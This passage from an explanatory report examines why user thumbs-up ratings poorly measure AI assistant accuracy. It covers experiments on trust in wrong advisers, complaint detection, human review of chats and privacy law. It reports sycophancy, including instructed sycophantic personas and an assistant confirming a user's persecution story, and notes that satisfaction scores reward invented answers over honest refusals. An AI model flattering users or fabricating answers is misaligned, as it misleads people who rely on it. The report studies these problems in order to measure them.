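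Correcting for who leaves ratings doesn't show how many answers were right. If the company knew that users were five times as likely to rate an answer they thought was bad, it could correctly calculate that 90% of the old version's answers and 93% of the new version's seemed good to users.

One expert review would not be enough either. If reviewers had found the old version's true rate of 80%, the company could have made the formula match it by lowering $k$ from 5 to 2.2, to account for the errors users missed as well. Applying the same $k$ to the new version's thumbs gives 86%, but the true rate is 78%. The correction fails because the new version's errors are harder to see, even though the buttons and users' clicking habits are the same.

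### Trust after repeated errors

Users might still learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable and rate it lower. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of learning in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly puzzles about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time. For some students it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one in all four. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students gave in.

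When students never saw the correct answers, 90% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 89% to the one that had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students had been very unsure of their answers to the fifth question. In another experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation, and 95% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 61% to the one that had always been wrong.

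Jones and colleagues then repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. They chose at random who would see the correct answers. For the fifth conversation, they picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so a student who gave in would be abandoning a correct belief.

| Students who gave in on the fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
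|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answers along the way | 67% | 21% |
| Did not see them | 38% | 48% |

With only about 50 students in each group, the difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. But as before, people adjusted their trust when they found out what had been true, and hardly at all otherwise. Trust was already high in the first conversation and fell only when there was evidence against it.

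In the laboratory, evidence of whether an answer was right arrived within seconds. Elsewhere, a tenant may wait weeks for that evidence to come in her landlord's reply, and someone who asks about the causes of a historical event may never get any. Until users have such evidence, their satisfaction and willingness to come back may be a poor measure of whether earlier answers were right.

The students who saw no correct answers were somewhat suspicious. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser had been wrong, they gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. But they also gave 4.0 to an adviser that had been wrong half the time, and they still followed the always-wrong adviser's advice.

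The percentages shouldn't be read as the share of errors that ordinary users accept, because an assistant instructed to mislead is more likely to fool people than one that makes unintentional mistakes. But the instructions given to students lowered the percentages by warning them that the adviser might be wrong and telling them to think critically. Few products show users such a warning before every question.

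### Agreement

Users approve some answers because the assistant takes their side, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or leaves out useful criticism. It differs from the persuasion in the earlier experiments because the user already holds the mistaken belief, and the assistant only has to leave it uncorrected.

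Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user offered a good reason. They instructed a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline no such instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy diverged when a user kept pushing for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was still correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

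Two hundred people then each discussed three policies (stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version came last on respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

The experiment can't show that people prefer an inaccurate assistant, because the accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings come from conversations about political opinions, which had no correct answers. Naveed and Fain also didn't separate disagreement from tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective version phrased its answers. Its average rating of 3.7 was still above the middle of the scale, and many participants might have given it a thumbs-up.

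Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the baseline. One reason may be that the baseline was already very agreeable. On three sets of questions where a neutral model would side with the user half the time, the baseline did so 72% to 80% of the time. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65% for the objective version. A company that asks users whether they like its current model may therefore be measuring sycophancy the model already has.

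*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) controlled better for tone. It used three versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, format and style, which differed only in whether they affirmed the user's views, stayed impartial or challenged them. Five hundred people described a personal situation, discussed it briefly with each version, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The affirming version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and, compared with those who chose the challenging version, that it was easiest to talk to. They weren't more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice.

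Nearly half of the participants chose differently, and each conversation lasted only three turns. But the appeal lasted in a longer study by the same researchers, in which people talked to one version every other day for three weeks. People with the affirming version kept rating it as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the impartial version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This measure was exploratory, but the result runs in the opposite direction to the helpfulness ratings, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies would not have captured it.

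Sharma and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to Claude conversations with disempowerment potential. This also suggests that users prefer affirmation, but it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues partly addresses this, since every participant tried the alternatives. It makes a real preference for affirmation more plausible, though its participants weren't the Claude users and their personal dilemmas mostly had no verifiable answer.

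Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Its training had explicitly favoured helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes chose the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Replacing human raters with a model that has learned from them therefore doesn't remove the raters' weaknesses.

The worst cases are too rare to affect an average. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. In some, the assistant endorsed a user's story of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". At that rate, the illustrative month would include fewer than 1,000 such conversations. If users rated 1% of them, there would be fewer than ten ratings, too few to visibly change the positivity rate whether they were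 positive or negative.

### When users do catch errors

The same experiments also contain evidence that users catch some errors. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues declined to approve about 70% of the faulty programs the model wrote before RLHF. They had ten minutes, relevant training and a way to run the code.

Knowing the subject also helps users resist wrong answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students' first conversation with the adviser was about questions whose answers they felt very sure of, though they were sometimes wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them, it won 84% of the arguments in which it was right and 57% of those in which it was wrong. So the students resisted false claims more than true ones even before the adviser had a track record. They no longer did so on the final questions in the first two experiments, where they had little confidence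 in their own answers.

Visible clues also affect whether users rely on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Better writing removes contradictions, and Wen and colleagues saw fewer of them after training. Sources are a more durable clue, if they are genuine and people open them.

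A programmer who runs the code should therefore notice a fairly high share of failures, while a tenant who asks about the law because she doesn't know it should notice a low share. This makes comparing positivity rates between subjects risky. Suppose the illustrative assistant is right 80% of the time on both programming and legal questions, and users notice 70% of the programming failures but only 20% of the legal ones. With the same clicking habits as before, the positivity rate is 55% for programming and 83% for law. A manager who assigned the expert reviewers to the subject with the lowest positivity rate would have them reading code, while most of the legal errors went unnoticed.

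## Why users reject correct answers, and what complaints still reveal

If the assistant had told the tenant the correct notice period, three months, she might well have clicked thumbs-down. She would have had to pay two more months of rent than she had hoped, and nothing in the answer would have proved it correct.

In the equations for the illustrative month, $w$ is the share of correct answers that users reject. Several studies have measured parts of $w$ or something close to it.

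### Answers that contradict the user

The tenant may believe the answer but resent it. Another user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When the assistant replies that it is Canberra, he types "No, it's Sydney". He objects because he thinks the assistant has made a mistake, not because he dislikes the answer, and he is trying to help.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how often people object when an assistant clearly challenges or endorses a position they have stated. Huang selected such replies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Language models then judged whether the assistant was right and whether the user pushed back in the next message by disputing the reply or insisting on the original position.

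| Share of users who pushed back | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| After an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users objected to about one in five of the assistant's correct challenges. Disagreement from the assistant raised the objection rate by about 12 percentage points, while an error raised it by about 5, so an objection was better evidence that the assistant had disagreed than that it had been wrong. The effect of errors is uncertain, though. When a second model judged correctness on a subset of the challenges, users had objected to 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones.

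The one-in-five figure is probably too high for ordinary disagreements, because Huang selected unusually clear challenges and counted only users who replied. In a random sample of 50 challenges, the rate was 8% to 10%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 22%. The laboratory figure is similar. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who felt very sure of their answers kept disagreeing with a correct adviser in 16% of arguments. Neither study separates people who thought the assistant was mistaken from people who disliked what it told them, and neither do the low ratings that Naveed and Fain's participants gave the more accurate persona.

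A company could use simulated users, which are language models that play the customer, to measure $w$ on any number of answers already known to be correct, but only if the simulators react as real users do. Huang's main simulator, based on a GPT model, reacted far more to errors than real people did. It pushed back on 21% of correct challenges and 49% of incorrect ones. It also pushed back on 16% of correct endorsements and 58% of incorrect ones, so it often disputed the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong. A company that relied on this simulator would greatly overestimate how well complaints track errors. Two Claude simulators responded to disagreement more like real users did, but they pushed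 back far too often overall.

### Refusals and admissions of doubt

Suppose a user writing a speech asks who first said a famous line, and the assistant replies that it can't find a reliable source. That may be the best available answer, but the user still has no name to use. An assistant that invented one would have seemed more useful to the user.

In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants who encountered refusals were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (plausible statements the model made up), and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining the reason for a refusal raised satisfaction considerably, especially when refusals were rare. Even so, average satisfaction across all responses stayed slightly below that of participants who saw no refusals. A company that judged its assistant by satisfaction could therefore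 improve its score by replacing honest refusals with made-up answers.

Refusals probably account for few complaints. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in Chatbot Arena logs and under 1% in WildChat logs, and that they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. The team didn't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, so these logs don't show how often users reject a justified refusal.

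### Complaints about something other than the answer

Some users change the request after seeing the answer. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The second message looks like a correction in the log, even though the reply was a good answer to the original question.

The automatic filter in the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified just over half of the complaints as due to the user's own taste or circumstances. That share can't be used to measure how often users changed their requests, because it also includes matters of taste, such as "make it shorter". A human reviewer checked 165 of the filter's classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

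Other users click thumbs-down under a correct answer because they are unhappy with the product. A programmer might have waited forty seconds for working code, reached the message limit right afterwards, or found that a table runs off the edge of the phone screen. The company should hear about these problems, but an expert in programming can't fix them. None of the five categories that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2024 covered such complaints, so their counts can't show how common the complaints are. The BlenderBot data contain a hint, since crowdworkers approved of messages users had disliked for "other" reasons more often than of messages disliked for any named fault.

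### How many complaints fall on correct answers

Suppose users of the illustrative assistant reject 5% of its 800,000 good answers and notice half of its 200,000 failures. As before, they rate 5% of the answers they think are bad and 1% of those they think are good.

| | Answers | Seem bad to the user | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 800,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 7,600 |
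| Failures | 200,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 7,000 | 8,600 |

Users give 2,000 of the 7,000 thumbs-down (29%) to correct answers and 1,000 of the 8,600 thumbs-up to failures. The positivity rate is 55%, down from 64% when users never rejected a correct answer.

If users click equally readily whether or not their complaint is justified, the share of thumbs-down that fall on correct answers is

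$$\frac{(N-F)\,w}{(N-F)\,w + F\,m}$$

The share of thumbs-down given to correct answers rises as the assistant improves. If the number of failures fell from 200,000 to 50,000 and users' judgement stayed the same, about two thirds of the thumbs-down would be on correct answers, because there would be more correct answers to reject. The share also differs between subjects. If users notice 70% of programming failures but only 20% of legal ones, and reject 5% of correct answers in both, then 22% of programming complaints and 50% of legal complaints are mistaken.

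In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026), students in an online web development course could mark AI-written hints about their code as Good or Poor. They cast only 45 votes, of which 31 were Poor. The researchers reread the rejected hints next to each student's other submissions and the correct solution. Three of the 31 hints were correct, and the students had used them in the solutions that finally worked.

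About 10% of the 31 rejections were mistaken, but that share depends on the standard used to judge the hints. In twelve cases, the hint pointed to something that could reasonably count as a flaw, but the course materials did it the same way. If those hints also count as acceptable, up to 15 of the rejections were mistaken. The students had also tested the advice before complaining. They typically voted Poor on their eighth submission and Good on their first. People who can't test their answers this way are likely to make more mistakes.

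These figures measure the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas $w$ is the share of correct answers that users reject. To measure $w$, someone has to check answers that nobody complained about.

### Reading feedback from the conversation

Few users click feedback buttons, so companies also look for feedback in what users write next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model each conversation along with descriptions of five kinds of feedback, and asked it to quote any feedback and identify its kind. A script discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. The method extracted nearly 174,000 pieces of feedback from about 334,000 conversations, with about 15 negative pieces for every positive one.

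Each kind has an innocent or misleading twin.

| What the user writes | Kind of feedback | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in new words | Repeat or rephrase | The user has thought of a better question |
| "No, it's Sydney" | Correction | The user is wrong |
| "That's incorrect" | Objection without a correction | The answer was true but unwelcome |
| "Are you sure?" | Request for clarification | A correct answer surprised the user |
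| "Thanks" | Praise | Politeness, or relief at a wrong answer |

Even the first step, recognising that a message is feedback, is difficult. After an assistant described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The software classified this as a request for clarification, but the human annotator considered it a new question. Other messages belong in two categories. In one that Liu and colleagues found, a user praised the answer and asked the model to continue from step 17.

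The 2024 method found just over half of the feedback the annotator marked, and it put about a third of what it found in the wrong category. It never used the category for objections without a correction. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt and tested it on 109 conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. The new prompt still found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. The human annotators agreed with each other much more closely, so the weakness is mainly in the software.

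Newer models should do better, but they still miss a good deal. The judge Huang used in 2026 caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set, although people also labeled 88% of the messages it flagged in real conversations as negative feedback. Its flags are fairly trustworthy, but a count of them would be far too low. If a company switches to a better detector, the count will rise even if the answers haven't changed.

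### The dispute over learning from complaints

Researchers disagree about whether users' complaints can help improve a model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of answers that had drawn complaints, one from scratch and one using the complaint. A preference model then compared the two. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, the version that used the complaint won only 48% of the time when the preference model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

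The team also trained two small models on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on complaint-based rewrites did better in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, they did worse in all four. One explanation the researchers offer is that many WildBench requests are already precise. Learning from complaints may teach a model to guess at what users want but haven't said, which can make answers worse when the request already spells everything out.

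Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback works but graders don't detect the improvement. As described earlier, both a large model and a small one resolved more issues when shown the complaint. Yet when a strong language model compared the large model's two revisions, it chose the one written without the complaint 55% of the time and the one written with it 33% of the time. The rest were ties.

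To check the grader for mistakes, the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not. The grader should have chosen the repaired answer every time. It chose the large model's repaired answer in 34% of the real cases and 55% of those with planted errors. In another test with planted errors, the large model graded the small model's revisions. It chose the repaired answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. A model that can't find an error when revising an answer also tends to overlook it when grading. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the grader seems to have favored.

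The evidence from planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. The 34% figure is much weaker because it depends on the automatic check, which agreed poorly with a human reader on real conversations. A revision also counted as "fixed" if it addressed the user's complaint, even though complaints can be wrong. If a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model changes its correct answer to agree, the revision counts as fixed, but a grader would be right to prefer the original.

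The reply also fits the first of Liu and colleagues' experiments better than the second. In the first, a grader compared two repairs of the same answer and could have missed the better one. In the second, it scored answers to new questions, where there was no earlier complaint to address. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training but did not test this. The two sets of results are compatible, since a justified complaint can help a model repair the answer it refers to even if a large, unchecked collection of complaints can be a poor guide to answering other users.

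### Complaints as leads

Complaints are useful for finding failures. If experts reviewed all 7,000 thumbs-down in the illustrative month, they would find 5,000 failures, compared with about 1,400 in a random sample of 7,000 answers. But those 5,000 are only 2.5% of the month's failures, and all of them come from the half that users noticed. Reviewing complaints therefore can't show experts how many other failures there were or give them examples of failures that fool users.

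A complaint is also more useful when the user says what went wrong. In tests with planted errors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of errors repaired by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Naming the problem raised the share by about 6 and 17 points, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it by about 9 and 32.

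Users seldom go into that much detail. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained feedback, often as vague as "wrong". Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in a third of the conversations they checked by hand, but they had excluded conversations too short to contain a reaction. The *Feedback by Design* team interviewed 16 users, 11 of them experienced with complex tasks, and identified four barriers to feedback.

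- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user starts a new chat or finishes the job alone. A serious failure may then leave no complaint at all.
- **Verifiability.** Checking takes too long, so the user skims the answer. One participant called this "more of a gut check".
- **Communication.** The user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness.** The user writes "try again" because it is easier than explaining.

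Some of the inexperienced participants didn't know they could give feedback. Another participant, using an assistant to learn, said "I hold back because I'm also learning from its response". The tenant could easily hold back for the same reason. The study had too few interviews to show how common each barrier is, but all four would make users more likely to complain about errors that are easy to see and describe than about others.

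Better design can lower these barriers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built a chat tool that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or have the model ask questions until a vague objection became specific. Twenty people used both this tool and ChatGPT for writing tasks. The researchers report that participants gave more and better feedback with the new tool, where "better" meant that the feedback referred to the goal, was clear, and told the model what to change. They did not score whether the feedback was correct, but mistaken corrections were probably rare because the tasks drew on participants' own experiences, which they knew better than any model.

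On other subjects, a detailed complaint can still be wrong. If the tenant highlighted the words "three months" and commented "should be one month, please fix", her feedback would meet all three criteria. An expert would have to read the conversation and find out where she lives to see that the assistant was right.

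## Which conversations may be read, and how long they may be kept

A lawyer who reads the tenant's conversation to check the answer may also learn about a divorce, a debt or an illness that the tenant probably didn't expect a stranger to know about. So before a company draws a sample for review, it has to decide which conversations its reviewers may read. Those conversations make up the sampling frame, and a conversation outside it has no chance of being selected.

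### Project Lily

OpenAI's practice became widely known in September 2026, when Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full, and to rate and criticise the replies. He had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of his investigation, adds that reviewers first write down what the user was trying to do, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven.

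These scores don't measure accuracy. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers flag obvious mistakes but otherwise look at whether the reply addresses the question and avoids flattery, a patronising tone and too many emojis. A reviewer could give the tenant's wrong answer a high score without breaking any instruction. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks facts. If so, OpenAI needs people to read conversations to check facts too.

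Above each conversation, reviewers see a "user memories summary" that describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes indicates where they live. Reviewers don't see usernames, and a model called Privacy Filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and details that are personal only in context, especially in short conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, found a similar warning on OpenAI's page about the filter.

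In the tenant's case, the summary would be both the biggest privacy risk and the most useful information on the reviewer's screen. A neighbour might recognise her from her town, job and divorce, even without her name. But a lawyer needs to know which country she lives in to tell whether one month's notice is enough.

How clearly OpenAI had told users about this is debatable. When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked where the company had disclosed that contractors might read users' prompts, OpenAI didn't answer directly. After the story was published, it pointed to a help page stating that people may review content to improve the models. Tom's Hardware established that this notice was at least two years old, but few of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users are likely to have read it. In some of the conversations that contractors reviewed, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

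Two days after the report, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

### What the providers' policies allow

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, and Google discloses the practice in its privacy notice. The three companies differ in whose conversations people may read and how long those conversations may be kept.

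ChatGPT users on Free, Plus and Pro accounts share their conversations for model improvement by default but can switch this off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers open conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out removes only the last reason. Measuring quality is not listed separately and most naturally falls under improving the models, so a company with similar rules should probably exclude people who have opted out when it samples conversations to measure quality.

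Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* states that when users allow their chats to be used to improve Claude, only a small number of staff who work on model training can access them. Software separates each conversation from the user's ID before these staff see it, and Anthropic also uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. In 2025 Anthropic required users to choose whether to allow this use of their chats before they could continue using the product. IBTimes Australia calls this approach structurally different from OpenAI's default, whereas Tom's Hardware says such settings are on by default in every chatbot it could think of.

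Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google's reviewers, including people at outside firms, read a subset of chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. They judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Of the three companies' published descriptions, this is the closest to a review of ground truth, though Google does not describe how it chooses the subset.

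The effect of opting out also varies. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI stops using new conversations but may still review earlier ones. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to leave both old and new chats out of future training. Google stops using future chats to improve its models, though people may still read some of them for safety reasons. All three make exceptions for safety or security. OpenAI, for example, may use conversations from Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the account's owner has opted out.

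Rating a reply can let a company use a conversation that the user's settings would otherwise exclude. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns people who have opted out of training that if they rate a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback to Google, it collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including any files in them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID. The tenant might think she was rating only a sentence about notice periods, when she was also sharing everything else she had written in that chat.

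The companies keep conversations for different lengths of time, depending on what has happened to them.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months unless the user changes the period; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
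| Rated chats | No separate period given | 5 years | Up to 3 years after review |
| Chats that reviewers have read | No separate period given | No separate period given | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |

These periods have exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats from deletion if the company has already stripped them of identifying details and separated them from the account, or if it must keep them for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's wording has changed. Its 2025 announcement gave a 30-day retention period for people who didn't allow training, whereas its current page applies the 30 days to chats that users delete.

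OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models, and Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve its own. People probably choose these modes for the questions they most want to keep private, such as those about health, money or legal trouble. If so, the sampling frame is missing some of the conversations in which a wrong answer could do the most harm.

Business customers are the other large gap. By default, OpenAI doesn't use content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. Google told business customers in 2025 that people don't review their Gemini content. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' conversations by default either, but its page for those customers makes the same exception for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as its consumer rules. If an employee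 clicks one of these buttons, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and can keep it for up to five years. Employers can switch the buttons off.

Some business text is also deleted quickly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists a 30-day retention period for text sent through the API, with exceptions, while its *API and data retention* describes prompts and replies as not retained by default, except with certain powerful models. For customers with a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic generally stores no text but keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the software that flags dangerous use. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required even these customers to accept retention when they use models in its Mythos class, a group of its most capable ones. Retention doesn't by itself allow anyone to read the text for a quality review.

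### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company's privacy policy can permit. It applies to information about an identifiable person, which includes most of what people tell an assistant about themselves. Five of its rules apply directly to reviewing conversations.

- **Purpose limitation.** A company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The tenant gave her details to get an answer, so a company that also wants to check answers needs to have stated that purpose or be able to show that it is compatible. The law treats statistical work as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Estimating a failure rate arguably fits that exception better than training a model does.
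- **Data minimisation.** The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A reviewer of the tenant's answer needs her country, and perhaps her type of lease, but not a summary of her past conversations. The word "adequate" matters too, since a reviewer can't judge a conversation from which someone has removed every relevant fact.
- **Storage limitation.** A company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. It can keep truly anonymous results indefinitely.
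- **Special categories.** Health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects have stronger protection. A company needs a specific exception to process such data, and explicit consent is the most obvious one.
- **The duty to inform.** A company must tell people why it collects their data and who will receive it, at least by category.

The protection for special categories is hard to apply to a chatbot because users mention these subjects without being asked. Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using chats to improve its models. This basis requires a company to weigh its interests against the user's, and special-category data also requires one of the specific exceptions. A company that avoids the problem by excluding every conversation about health can't measure how often its medical answers are wrong.

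Removing names from conversations before sending them to contractors doesn't remove the duty to tell users who will receive them. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. An EU banking authority had sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without telling them that Deloitte would receive the comments. The court held that this duty applies when the organisation collects the data, and that it depends on whether that organisation can identify people, even if the recipient can't. Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed users this information when it collected their conversations. But the case wasn't about OpenAI and doesn't settle whether a notice on a help page is enough.

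The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep records. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them to log events automatically, and must keep the logs for at least six months and monitor how well the systems perform in use. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Most everyday questions to a general assistant fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, the logs need not contain every word of a conversation, and data-protection law still limits how long a company may keep personal details.

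Whether HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, protects information depends on who holds it. The law covers most doctors, hospitals and insurers, and the contractors who handle patient data for them. It usually doesn't protect symptoms that someone types into a consumer chatbot. If a hospital uses an assistant on patient records, the vendor needs a contract that binds it to HIPAA's rules. The hospital may use those records to assess the quality of care without asking each patient, but it generally has to limit access to the minimum necessary.

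HIPAA also allows a hospital to share records freely once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including most locations smaller than a state and all dates more precise than a year. The remaining data works well for counting diagnoses, but a reviewer checking an answer about whether a patient took two drugs too close together needs the missing dates. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which can preserve more detail.

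A court can also order a company to keep text that it would otherwise delete. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that an order in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI made the company preserve deleted and temporary chats from mid-May 2025. Many users had believed that these chats were gone. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still lists legal requirements among the exceptions to its 30-day deletion rule. A company therefore can't promise deletion unconditionally. Such an order doesn't enlarge the sampling frame, because keeping a chat as possible evidence doesn't entitle the company to use it for quality review.

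### What safeguards cost the reviewer

Redaction is the most common safeguard. The software can expose the user by missing details, or make the answer impossible to judge by removing details unnecessarily. If it deletes the tenant's city, country and moving date, the lawyer can only write "cannot tell". A better filter would replace her city with her country or state, and her moving date with the number of weeks until she leaves. The company could also let reviewers request a missing detail from a colleague with wider access, though this takes time.

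Reviewers should record every "cannot tell" rather than skip to another conversation. Questions that depend on personal details are probably harder for the assistant too, so dropping them would make the failure rate look lower than it is.

Access controls reduce the number of people who could misuse a conversation. OpenAI limits access to people who need it, trains its staff in privacy and security, and records each time someone opens a user's content. But such limits can keep out the people best qualified to judge. A company reviewing a tenant's conversation, for example, may employ nobody who knows tenancy law in the tenant's country. It then has to give an outside lawyer access, as OpenAI gives access to contractors, or accept a judgement from someone less qualified. A viewing system that prevents copying also slows down reviewers who need to look up a statute.

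Asking users for consent when they rate a response gives them control over that particular conversation. Anthropic's help page shows the message that appears when someone submits a thumbs up or thumbs down. A clear message is fairer to users, but it may also change who responds. If the tenant learns that rating a response will send the company everything she wrote about her divorce, she may decide not to do it. Someone who asked for a pasta recipe has no such reason to hesitate. The ratings would then include even fewer of the conversations that experts most need to see. The tenant's consent also doesn't cover her landlord or former husband, whose details may be in the same chat.

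A company could instead pick conversations at random and ask the users for permission to review them, whether or not they had rated anything. Many would refuse or ignore the request, but the company would know how many people it had asked and what subjects the refused conversations covered. It can't know this about people who never considered giving a rating.

Some analysis can be done without anyone reading the conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses Claude to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group, and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see each group's size and description, such as "tenants asking about notice periods", but not the conversations themselves.

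Clio is good at showing what people use an assistant for. It can't replace a lawyer's review, because a summary saying that a tenant asked about notice periods and got a clear reply would be the same whether the reply was right or wrong. Discarding small groups protects people whose situation is unusual, but it also hides rare failures. If the company may automatically process conversations outside the sampling frame, the group sizes still show a reviewer how many of them there are on each subject.

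### What unreadable conversations do to the estimate

Suppose that reviewers may not read 40% of the illustrative assistant's million answers, because of opt-outs, temporary chats and business contracts. Experts find that 20% of the other 600,000 are failures, which makes 120,000. The overall failure rate would be 12% if none of the unreadable answers failed, and 52% if all 400,000 did. The experts cannot tell from the readable answers alone where in that range the true rate lies.

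Let $u$ be the share of answers that reviewers can't read, $r$ the failure rate among readable answers and $x$ the failure rate among the rest. The overall failure rate is

$$f = (1-u)\,r + u\,x$$

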